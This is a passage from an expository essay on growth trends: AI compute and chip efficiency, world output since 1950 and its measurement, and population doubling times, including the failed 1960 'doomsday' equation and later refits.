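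These figures use the peak speeds on specification sheets. Real performance also depends on software, memory and the connections between chips, so it can grow faster or slower than peak speed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. Purchase prices can also be a poor guide to the cost of using chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% in early 2026 because supply was tight.

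### Energy efficiency

Computing power per watt has grown more slowly than computing power per dollar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. According to Epoch AI's summary of the results, the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year while their power use doubled every year. Their performance per watt therefore grew 25% a year, doubling every 3.1 years.

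Two other calculations give similar results. In Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia's B200, first sold in late 2024, has 2.5 times the computing power of the H100, first sold in 2022, but draws 1,200 watts instead of 700. Computing power per watt therefore rose 47% in just over two years, which is equivalent to doubling every four years. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that their computing power grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to 1.7 million. These figures imply that computing power per watt doubled every 2.5 years, but Epoch AI derived the computing power from the wattage and the chips' specifications, so this is not an independent measurement.

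Computing power per watt doubles every 2.5 to 4 years, far too slowly to keep power use level when total computing power doubles in less than one. The largest AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts by 2030 if the trends of 2019 to 2025 continued.

### Compute for training and in total

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues divided its history into three eras. Training compute doubled about every 20 months until around 2010, close to the pace of Moore's law, and then about every six months as deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, spread. From about 2015 a separate group of much larger models appeared. The dividing lines are sensitive to outliers, and Epoch AI later found that two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, were enough to make growth look faster before their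 release and slower afterwards.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the newest estimate, a fivefold increase every year since 2020 for language models among the five largest of their time. The trend for notable AI models since 2010 is 4.1-fold a year, but this sample is broader, so the difference is weak evidence of acceleration. The latest part of the trend is also uncertain, because companies have disclosed little about their leading models since early 2025.

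The world's total AI compute is usually measured in units of one H100's computing power. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of these were in operation, because installation takes months. The total tripled during 2025. New compute sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will slow towards the same rate. Sales growth shows signs of slowing further, but Epoch AI notes that these signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

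| Quantity | Sample | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of AI chips | 24 chips, 2023–2025 | × 1.49 | 1.7 years |
| Performance per watt of leading AI supercomputers | Over 500 systems, 2019–2025 | × 1.25 | 3.1 years |
| Training compute | Five largest language models at any time, since 2020 | × 5 | 5.2 months |
| New AI compute sold per quarter | Sales of major chip designers, since 2024 | × 2.5 | 9 months |
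| Total AI compute sold to date | Same sales data, 2025 only | × 3 | 7.6 months |

Training compute and total compute double in months, but the performance of the underlying technology takes years to double, so most of their growth must come from something else.

### Better chips, longer runs and more money

Training compute is a product of three main factors:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × length of the run

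Epoch AI estimated the growth of each factor from 63 leading models released since 2018. The number of chips grew by 69% a year, the speed of each chip by 41% and the length of the training run by 53%. Counted in doublings, more chips contributed about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs 33% and faster chips 27%. The three rates multiply to 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold growth measured directly, because many models lack data on at least one factor. A fourth factor, the share of a chip's peak speed that training uses, seems to have risen by about 10% a year, but only 22 models have figures for it.

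Chips have become more expensive as well as faster, so not all of their added speed represents cheaper computing. The GB300 is about 200 times as powerful as the P100 but costs 5.5 times as much. Epoch AI's estimate that hardware performance per dollar grew by 35% a year over the longer run can be used to separate technological progress from higher spending. The number and speed of chips together grew by a factor of 1.69 × 1.41, or 2.38, a year. Dividing by 1.35 leaves growth of 76% a year in the value of the chips used to train a single model. By this calculation, cheaper computing contributed 23% of the growth in training compute, more expensive sets of chips 44% and longer training runs 33%.

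Longer runs also cost more because they occupy the chips for longer, so spending in the broad sense accounts for about 77% of the doublings in training compute. A separate calculation gives a similar share. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, which accounts for 78% of the doublings in a fivefold annual increase in compute. With a constant budget, training compute would have doubled about every two years instead of every five months.

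The length of a run has a natural limit. A run that must end by a certain date starts earlier if it is longer, and so has to use older chips and methods. If these improve at a continuous rate g, a run of T years achieves an amount proportional to

T · e^(−g·T)

which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year. Together with the 35% from hardware, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, about 8.6 months. Runs have lengthened by about 40% a year since 2020 in a sample of 38 models, and would reach this limit around 2027, although the uncertainty runs from 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, a fivefold increase each year would shrink to 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

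### How long spending can keep growing

Sales of AI chips show how much of the recent growth in total compute came from spending. The table gives totals of Epoch AI's quarterly figures, in 2025 dollars.

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in computing power per dollar | Growth in computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | × 3.1 | × 1.23 | × 3.8 |
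| 2025 | $196 billion | × 1.6 | × 1.91 | × 3.1 |

Higher spending accounted for 85% of the doublings in computing power in 2024 but only 43% in 2025, when the Blackwell chips arrived. Over the two years together, it accounted for about two thirds. Larger budgets therefore contributed more than better chips, though a new generation of chips can reverse the order for a year.

Chips are only part of the cost of a data centre, which also needs buildings, power and networks. Tom's Hardware put capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at about $410 billion in 2025. By October 2026, Fortune reported plans for up to $740 billion in 2026, some of it unrelated to AI. Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, with spending by the largest companies growing by about 70% a year.

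That rate cannot last long. If world output grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation and AI spending grows by 70%, AI spending equal to 1% of world output in 2026 would reach 10% by about 2031 and exceed all of world output by about 2036. Financing may become difficult much sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, the companies as a group would have to draw on savings or raise money from lenders and investors.

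Individual developers can increase their compute faster than the industry for a time by taking a larger share of the total. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years and can then grow only as fast as the total.

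If spending on chips grew only as fast as the world economy, about 3% a year after inflation, and price-performance kept growing by 49% a year, the compute sold each year would double about every 1.6 years instead of every nine months. For leading developers to keep quadrupling their compute every year once they could no longer increase their share of the total, capital spending would have to more than double annually, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

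## World output since 1950

Rapid progress in chips need not mean rapid progress elsewhere. World output covers everything people produce for sale, from rice to surgery, plus government services. It is now about 17 times as large as in 1950, but it grew fastest in the 1960s.

### What GDP counts

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year, and world output is the sum for all countries. If a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells bread for $4, GDP includes only the $4 for the bread. Adding up all three sales would give $7, which counts the wheat three times and the milling twice.

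Economic historians Bolt and van Zanden describe three ways to reach this figure. Statisticians can add up the value each business adds to its materials ($1 + $1 + $2 = $4), the spending on final goods ($4), or the wages, rents, interest and profits people earn from production ($4). Historians rarely have complete records for any of the three, so they combine the records that survive.

GDP leaves out unpaid housework and most of what people get for free. It also values goods at their market price, which may be far below what they are worth to the buyer.

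### Constant prices and purchasing power

Nominal GDP values each year's output at that year's prices, so inflation raises it even if production stays the same. In the World Bank data tabulated in Worldometer's *Global Real GDP*, nominal world output rose 68-fold from 1962 to 2023, but output at constant prices rose only 7.7-fold. In the 1970s nominal output grew by 14% a year, enough to double about every five years, while real growth was slowing to 3.8%.

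Exchange rates distort nominal figures too. In 2015 nominal world output fell by 5.7%, from $80.0 trillion to $75.5 trillion, although real output grew by 3.1%. The dollar had risen, so output in other currencies converted into fewer dollars.

Constant prices remove inflation, but measured growth still depends on which year's prices statisticians use. Guthmann (2025), in *On the measurement of growth over the long run*, illustrates this with an imaginary economy in which productivity rises by 1% a year in food and 5% in manufacturing. Manufactured goods become cheaper relative to food, so they get more weight at first-year prices than at later ones. At first-year prices, output grows by 4.85% a year and quadruples in 30 years. With base years that move forward every decade, it grows by 3.86% a year and triples. Many rich countries now compare each year only with the next and chain the results,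 a method that gives 4.12% a year in this example.

Comparing output across countries also requires adjusting for differences in prices. A haircut costs much less in India than in the United States, so market exchange rates make Indian output look smaller than it is. Purchasing power parity (PPP) rates correct for this by measuring how much local currency buys what one dollar buys in the United States. Every few years, the World Bank's International Comparison Program collects the prices used to calculate these rates.

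PPP rates are less reliable for years further from the price survey. Bolt and van Zanden found that applying the 2011 rates to earlier centuries makes Iraq the richest country in 1820, partly because oil was so expensive in 2011. Newer surveys can also change the estimated size of a large economy. Chinese prices rose relative to American ones between 1990 and 2011, which lowered the estimate of China's output per person in 2011 by 23%.

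### The main sources

The Maddison Project combines historical research with official statistics and uses purchasing power parity (PPP) rates. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023* covers 169 countries up to 2022. The World Bank has yearly figures at market exchange rates from 1960 and at PPP from 1990. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes recent estimates and forecasts, and its headline world growth rate uses PPP weights.

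Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* uses World Bank figures from 1990 onward and extends them to earlier years with Maddison growth rates.

Poor countries have a larger share of world output at PPP than at market exchange rates, so PPP weights give a higher world growth rate when poor countries grow faster than rich ones. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* explains that the Maddison Project also adjusts each country's growth between 1990 and 2011 so that the series agrees with the price surveys for both years.

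Estimates of China's growth also differ. Guthmann estimates that its output grew 5.6% a year from 1960 to 2019, and gives the official figure as 7.6%. The Maddison Project's figures are lower than the official ones too. China produced about 5% of world output in 1960 and 16% in 2016 at PPP, so a two-point difference in its growth rate changes world growth by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

### Growth by decade

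Bolt and van Zanden estimate world output per person at $3,351 in 1950 and $14,700 in 2016, in 2011 dollars. Multiplying by population gives total world output of about $8.4 trillion in 1950 and $111 trillion in 2016, a 13-fold increase. Our World in Data's *Which countries achieved economic growth?* attributes this increase to an almost threefold rise in population and a 4.4-fold rise in output per person.

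World output grew another 20% between 2016 and 2023, according to World Bank data. If output then grew by 3% in 2024, and by 3.5% in 2025 as the IMF estimates, it reached about $140 trillion in 2025, roughly 17 times the 1950 level.

That is slightly more than four doublings. The first took until about 1965, the second until 1981, the third until 2002 and the fourth until about 2023, so the doubling times were roughly 15, 17, 21 and 21 years. Measured at market exchange rates, the doubling time lengthened even more. Output doubled in the 15 years after 1962 and again in the 23 years to 2000, but in 2023 it was almost 4% short of doubling again.

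The table shows growth in percent per year. The PPP columns combine Bolt and van Zanden's output per person with population figures. The market-rate columns come from Worldometer's table, where the first period begins in 1962.

| Period | Population | Output per person (PPP) | World output (PPP) | Output per person (market rates) | World output (market rates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.7 | | |
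| 1960–1970 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| 1970–1980 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 1980–1990 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 1990–2000 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2000–2010 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 2010–2016 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 2016–2023 | 1.0 | | | 1.7 | 2.7 |

By both measures, growth was fastest in the 1960s and fell sharply afterwards. The slowdown is usually dated to 1973, when oil prices rose steeply. At market rates, world output grew by 5.3% a year from 1962 to 1973 and by 3.0% a year over the next fifty years. Population growth fell from 2.1% to 1.5%, and growth in output per person fell from 3.1% to 1.5%. Slower population growth therefore explains less than a third of the slowdown.

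In the 2000s, world growth recovered to 4.2% at PPP but stayed at 3.0% at market rates. Only the PPP series could be read as evidence of a new acceleration.

The newest growth figures are close to the average since 1973. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the IMF expects growth of 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025. At 3.1%, output would double in about 23 years. In *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%*, a Xinhua report, 耿 and 刘 (2026) give the forecast for 2027 as 3.4%. They add that disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz could lower 2026 growth by 0.9 percentage points, so growth would be only about 4% even without the disruption.

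Growth in a single year can be more misleading than growth over a decade. World output grew by 6.4% in 2021, the fastest rate since 1973, but it had shrunk by 2.9% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, so growth over the two years averaged only 1.6% a year.

### Catching up with the frontier

A poor country can grow quickly by adopting machines, crops and methods that already exist elsewhere, while economies at the technological frontier have to grow mostly through new ideas. World growth includes both kinds of growth, so it can rise without any change in the pace of invention.

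Bolt and van Zanden's figures for output per person show the difference.

| Country | Growth per year, 1950–1970 | Growth per year, 1970–1990 | Growth per year, 1990–2016 | Share of US level, 1950 | Share of US level, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Japan | 8.4% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 20% | 71% |
| China | 2.8% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 5% | 24% |
| India | 1.7% | 2.1% | 4.2% | 6% | 12% |

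Japan grew at 8.4% a year while it was far behind the United States, and its growth slowed as the gap narrowed. By 1990 its output per person was 81% of the American level, and since then Japan has grown more slowly than the United States. China and India started their fastest growth decades later, from a much lower level.

The United States usually represents the frontier because it has been among the richest countries for more than a century. Jones (2016) reports in *The Facts of Economic Growth* that US output per person rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014 at 2009 prices, or just under 2% a year. Jones calculates that growth averaged 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23% from 1929 to 2007, but warns against concluding that the rate is rising, because growth after 1950 was uneven: 2.50% until 1973, 1.82% until 1995, 2.55% until 2001 and 1.72% until 2007. Economists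 disagree about why long-run growth has been so steady.

Robert Lucas (2000), in *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century*, built a simple model of how catch-up affects world growth. The leading country grows at a constant rate. Other countries stagnate until they begin to industrialise, at different dates, and then grow faster the further they are behind the leader. World growth rises as more countries begin to industrialise, but eventually falls towards the leader's rate as they catch up.

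World growth can rise and fall even if growth in the frontier countries stays constant. Suppose that frontier countries produce 60% of world output and grow by 2% a year, while the rest stagnate. World growth is then 0.6 × 2%, or 1.2%. If countries with half of the remaining output start growing by 6% a year, world growth doubles to 2.4%, and if the others join them before the shares have changed much, it reaches about 3.6%. Once they have all caught up and slowed to the frontier's rate, it falls to 2%.

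The fast growth of the 1960s fits this account, since Western Europe and Japan were then catching up with the United States. The recovery in growth in the 2000s, measured at PPP, fits it too. Output per person grew by 0.8% a year in the United States and the other "Western offshoots" (Canada, Australia and New Zealand), but by about 4.6% in both East Asia and South and Southeast Asia, and by 6.6% in Eastern Europe.

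The 1980s fit the model less well. World output per person grew by 1.3% a year, well below the American rate of 2.2%, because output per person fell in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East. Countries that have begun to catch up can fall behind again. World growth measured at PPP also has two peaks, while the model has one.

Convergence is far from complete, so world growth per person may take decades to settle at the frontier rate. In 2016 output per person in sub-Saharan Africa was 7% of the American level. The IMF expects emerging and developing economies to grow by 3.7% in 2026, compared with 2.1% for advanced economies. Until the gap closes, a burst of growth in poor countries could raise the world rate again, but it would be weak evidence that technology was advancing faster.

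### New goods and the price of light

GDP may understate progress because it accounts poorly for new and better goods. Suppose that a $1 candle gives 100 units of light and a new $1 lamp gives 1,000. A price index that compares only the prices of the two products shows no change, although the price per unit of light has fallen by 90%. Statisticians divide nominal output by such an index to get real output, so an index that overstates inflation leads them to understate real growth.

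Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, tested this by measuring the price of light instead of the prices of candles, lamps and fuel. The unit is the lumen-hour, the light from a one-lumen source burning for an hour. A candle gives off about 13 lumens, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, so it takes about 77 hours to produce 1,000 lumen-hours.

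HumanProgress' *lighting costs near nothing now* lists many of the study's results. A candle made from whale wax produced 0.1 lumens per watt, an electric filament bulb of 1883 produced 2.6, and a compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 produced 68. Wages also rose, so the working time needed for a given amount of light fell even faster. People in the Stone Age had to work about 58 hours, mostly gathering wood, for 1,000 lumen-hours of light. By 1800 this took a little over five hours, and by 1992 less than half a second.

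Conventional price indexes missed most of this improvement. Nordhaus calculated that they had overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the beginning of the nineteenth century. This is an error of 3.6 to 3.9% a year over 192 years.

Light is an extreme case, since few products have improved as much. If people spend 1% of their money on light, correcting an error of 3.9% a year in its price adds only about 0.04 percentage points to measured economic growth. The total error is large only if many other goods have similar errors. Medicine, transport and communication probably do to some degree, but a kilogram of rice or an hour of childcare has changed much less. Nordhaus's result is strong evidence that long-run growth has been faster than GDP shows, but much weaker evidence about the size of the difference.

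### Has the error grown?

Measured world output grew 5.3% a year before 1973 and 3.0% a year afterwards. If statisticians had missed one percentage point of growth every year, true growth would have been 6.3% and then 4.0%, which is just as large a slowdown. True growth could have held steady or risen only if they had missed more of it after 1973 than before.

Measurement error could explain the slowdown only if it had grown a great deal. At market exchange rates, world output per person rose from $5,454 in 1973 to $11,536 in 2023, in 2015 dollars. If it had kept growing at its pre-1973 rate of 3.1% a year, it would have reached about $25,600. Even if statisticians missed nothing before 1973, they would have to be missing more than half of output today.

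Some changes in measurement have probably reduced the error. The United States now uses hedonic methods, which estimate how much of a price change reflects better quality. In Guthmann's imaginary economy, counting a quality improvement of 1% a year in manufactured goods raises measured growth from 4.12% to 4.49%. Statistical agencies also record more of the economy than they once did. If they used to miss more of the fastest-growing parts, they understated past growth by more than recent growth.

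Digital goods may instead have made the error larger. Economists tested this possibility after growth in US output per hour slowed in the mid-2000s. Jones puts that growth at 3.0% a year from 1995 to 2000 but only 1.7% from 2007 to 2013. Free maps, search engines and videos spread in the same period, so GDP could plausibly have left out their benefits.

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, corrected the official prices of computers and related products. The official figures had missed a lot of improvement in these products both before and during the slowdown, but the United States made more of this equipment at home before the slowdown. The corrections therefore raised growth more for 1995 to 2004 than for later years, which made the slowdown slightly larger.

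Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, tested whether the slowdown appeared in the statistics because they missed gains from digital goods. Without the slowdown, yearly US output would have been about $3 trillion higher by the mid-2010s. Published estimates of what internet services are worth to their users fell far short of that amount. Productivity growth had also slowed in dozens of other countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that used or produced more digital technology.

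When a better product replaces an old one, statisticians often miss some of the improvement because they assume that the quality-adjusted price changed at the same rate as the prices of products that survived. In *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, Aghion and colleagues (2019) estimated that this error hid about half a percentage point of US growth a year between 1983 and 2013. The error grew only slightly after 2005, far too little to explain the slowdown in growth.

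These studies use different methods, and all find that measurement error does not account for most of the slowdown. They could not rule out that the error grew by one or two tenths of a percentage point, but correcting for that would still leave world growth well below its rate in the 1960s.

### Acceleration before and after 1950

Growth since 1950 has been faster on average than in any earlier period, although the size of the increase is uncertain. The 2020 version of the Maddison Project shows output per person growing by 1.01% a year from 1870 to 1950 and by 2.22% from 1950 to 2019. Guthmann argues that part of this increase comes from joining historians' reconstructions to official accounts. Official accounts tend to give higher growth, even for the same years. For the United States from 1929 to 1957, for example, they give 3.61% a year, while one leading reconstruction gives 2.95%.

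After adjusting for this, Guthmann finds growth of 1.07% a year before 1950 and 1.80% after it. The adjustment reduces the acceleration by about 40%. Growth after 1950 was again fastest at the start, at 2.5% a year from 1950 to 1970 compared with 1.6% from 1990 to 2010.

World output has accelerated since 1950 in absolute terms, but its percentage growth rate has fallen. At market rates and 2015 prices, the world added about $0.8 trillion a year to its output between 1962 and 1970 and $2.2 trillion a year between 2010 and 2023. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates rose with the size of the economy over most of recorded history, but that this acceleration has reversed over the last fifty years.

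## Population doubling times and the 1960 "doomsday" equation

World population followed a similar path to world output. Its doubling time shortened over thousands of years until its growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, and has lengthened since.

| Increase in population | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Growth from 4.5 million | 10,000–3000 BCE | about 1,900 years |
| 250 million to 500 million | Middle Ages to early modern period | nearly 700 years |
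| 500 million to 1 billion | 1650–1800 | 150 years |
| 1 billion to 2 billion | 1800–1930 | 130 years |
| 2 billion to 4 billion | 1930–1975 | 45 years |
| 2.5 billion to 5 billion | 1950–1987 | 37 years |
| 4 billion to 8 billion | 1975–2022 | 47 years |

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) estimates a prehistoric growth rate from archaeological reconstructions, and the prehistoric doubling time is calculated from that rate. Several of the later dates come from Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) and The Spectator Australia's *Should we fear falling birth rates more than over-population?* (2026). Dates before 1900 are rough because many countries had not yet counted their people.

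At its peak growth rate of 2.2% a year, population would have doubled in 32 years. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that population had reached about 8.3 billion by October 2026. The World Bank's count for mid-2023 was 8.06 billion, which implies growth of roughly 0.9% a year and a doubling time of nearly 80 years.

### The 1960 paper

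Population growth was close to its peak when *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper in *Science*, fitted a single formula to two thousand years of population estimates. Von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves.

The 1960 paper starts with the growth rate, which is the birth rate minus the death rate. Among nonhuman species, competition usually lowers this rate as numbers rise, so populations of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in laboratory dishes tend to follow a logistic curve.

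Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people might behave differently because they can communicate. In the language of game theory, animals that cannot communicate play against one another, while people can form coalitions. In the extreme case, the whole population acts as one player whose only opponent is nature. A larger coalition may protect its members better and improve their living conditions, so the growth rate may rise with numbers. The authors assumed that

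growth rate = a · N^(1/k)

where N is population and a and k are constants. This is the general growth equation with B equal to 1/k, and its solution is

N = K / (t0 − t)^k

where K is another constant and t0 is the date at which N becomes infinite.

The authors found 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, after discarding any that seemed to copy another. The best fit gave k = 0.990 ± 0.009, K = 179 billion ± 14 billion and t0 = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years. Estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, the formula is nearly the simple hyperbola

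N = C / (t0 − t)

with C at about 180 billion.

The value 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, with a margin of error from 2021 to 2032. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the choice of 13 November a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

For N to double, the time left until t0 must halve, so the doubling time is always half the time left. The equation gives a doubling time of 33 years in 1960, about 5 years in 2016 and less than six months at the end of 2025.

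"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" expressed great confidence in its date. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. The paper also noted that its forecast reached only 4% beyond the period of its data. That is true in years, but the forecast went much further beyond the data in population growth. By the formula, population doubled about five times between the year 0 and 1960, and it would have to double infinitely many times in the remaining 67 years.

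The formula also fails for the distant past. It gives a plausible 200,000 people a million years ago, but dates the first human to 200 billion years ago, about eight times the age of the universe as astronomers then estimated it. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot accepted that a formula based on communication is meaningless that far back.

### What the authors expected

The paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional, with population approaching infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Technology had fed more than 100 generations, and the paper predicted that it would feed at least three more. It said the authors' descendants would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

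To prevent this, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, it would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. They mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on larger families as possible methods.

Readers disagreed about how seriously to take the 1960 paper. In March 1961 *Science* published an eleven-page exchange in which Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961), in *Doomsday*, responded to the paper and its authors replied. The historian MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found in von Foerster's archive that he had also misread one of the letters. He wrote a withering rebuttal to it and had to revise it hurriedly when he learned that the letter was a joke.

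Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in the infinite population and wanted to draw attention to accelerating growth. Rocha (2026), who discussed the 1960 paper with von Foerster, argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that its larger point was that complex systems regulate themselves, so past data cannot predict their future. Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children.

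The paper supports part of each view. Von Foerster and his co-authors clearly hoped for regulation, but they called it "extraordinarily difficult" and treated smaller families as something society would have to bring about. They did not predict that birth rates would soon fall without such a mechanism. A woman in Nova Scotia came closer to that prediction in a November 1960 letter to von Foerster, quoted by MacEachern, in which she argued that overpopulation would soon be under control if women could have only the children they wanted. Von Foerster replied that he agreed.

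### Three decades of success

The table compares the formula's mid-year values with later population counts. The actual growth rates are averages over the periods in brackets.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Growth rate by the formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 2.0% (1960s) |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.0 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% (1970s) |
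| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5% | 1.8% (1980s) |
| 1997 | 6.3 billion | 5.8 billion | 3.4% | 1.5% (1990s) |
| 2023 | 54 billion | 8.1 billion | 29% | 1.0% (2016–2023) |

For about three decades the real population was slightly larger than the formula predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two checks published in *Science* during this time, James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?* (1975) and Umpleby's own *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987). In the table, population was about 10% above the formula in 1975 and 6% above it in 1987. *Binary Population Growth Processes*, by the physicist Fowler (1983), described annual growth as depending on the square of population, which is the same hyperbolic law.

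The formula's estimate overtook the actual population in about 1993, roughly halfway between the paper's publication and its doomsday. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* still puts the actual population ahead in 1994, while MacEachern told Newsweek that the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993. The estimate was 9% too high in 1997 and almost seven times the actual population in 2023. A month before the predicted date, it gave about 2 trillion people instead of 8.3 billion.

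The long agreement was weaker evidence for the hyperbola than it may seem. The population given by the formula only doubled between 1960 and 1993, and steady exponential growth of about 2% a year would also have produced a doubling. Growth rates are a more sensitive test. In the mid-1980s the formula implied growth of 2.4% a year, but population was growing by only 1.8%. Population was still above the formula's value in 1987 because rapid growth in the 1960s had pushed it higher, and slower growth took years to close the gap.

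A forecast based on a constant growth rate would have stayed accurate for longer but would also have failed. Keyfitz (1977) calculated in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* that population would double twice by 2050, to about 15 billion, if it kept growing at its then-current rate. The United Nations now expects about 9.7 billion in that year. Keyfitz also mentions people who thought food shortages would keep population at about 4 billion, but it has since doubled.

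### The demographic transition

The formula failed because of the demographic transition, the fall in death rates and later in birth rates that accompanies economic development. The population of a country with 40 births and 38 deaths a year per 1,000 people grows by 0.2% a year and takes 350 years to double. If better food, sanitation and medicine reduce deaths to 15 while births stay at 40, growth rises to 2.5% and the doubling time falls to 28 years. When births eventually fall to 15 as well, growth stops.

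The 1960 paper's reasoning fits the period when death rates were falling. People shared knowledge that kept more of them alive, so the population grew faster as it got larger. But a death rate cannot fall below zero, so growth without immigration cannot exceed the birth rate. Even where families are very large, there are rarely more than about 50 births a year per 1,000 people, which limits growth to about 5% a year. The formula required 5% growth by 2007, so it would have failed around then even if families had not become smaller.

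The equation failed earlier because families became smaller. Parents who expected their children to survive had fewer of them, women spent longer in education and paid work, and contraception became easier to get. The global birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). That is about the reduction von Foerster and colleagues thought necessary to stop growth, but the population is still growing because death rates have also fallen.

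A richer and better-connected population was now having fewer children, so a larger population no longer meant faster growth. The 24 estimates showed almost no sign of this change, although demographers had described the transition by the 1940s and birth rates had already fallen across much of Europe. Von Foerster and colleagues chose world totals partly to remove the effects of migration and local fluctuations, but the totals also hid the countries where the relationship between population size and growth had already stopped holding.

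### A new fit and a peak in 2030

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, repeated the analysis with estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Turning the simple hyperbola upside down gives

1/N = (t0 − t) / C

so hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line on a chart of 1/N against time, and the line reaches zero at t0. Johansen and Sornette had to choose t0 before they could draw their chart of population, but this one needs no such choice.

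The hyperbolic pattern holds only from about 1700 to 2000. The curve fitted to that period, with C at 263 billion, reaches infinity in 2030, close to the date predicted in 1960. Population also grew faster than exponentially before 1700, but much more gradually. The curve that fits those earlier millennia doesn't reach infinity until 3130 and would put today's population at about 0.8 billion.

Modern population estimates up to 1700 point to a date eleven centuries after 2026, which undermines the claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I. The longer hyperbola of 1960 seems to have depended partly on low figures for antiquity, since it gives about 95 million people for the year 0, half as many as Yakovenko's curve.

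Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose almost in proportion to population, by 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people. This is consistent with the explanation but only weak evidence for it, because a larger population would burn more fuel whatever caused its growth.

Since 2000 population has grown more slowly than the hyperbola, so the points on the chart lie above the straight line. Yakovenko therefore changed the equation so that 1/N can never reach zero:

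1/N = √((t0 − t)² + τ²) / C

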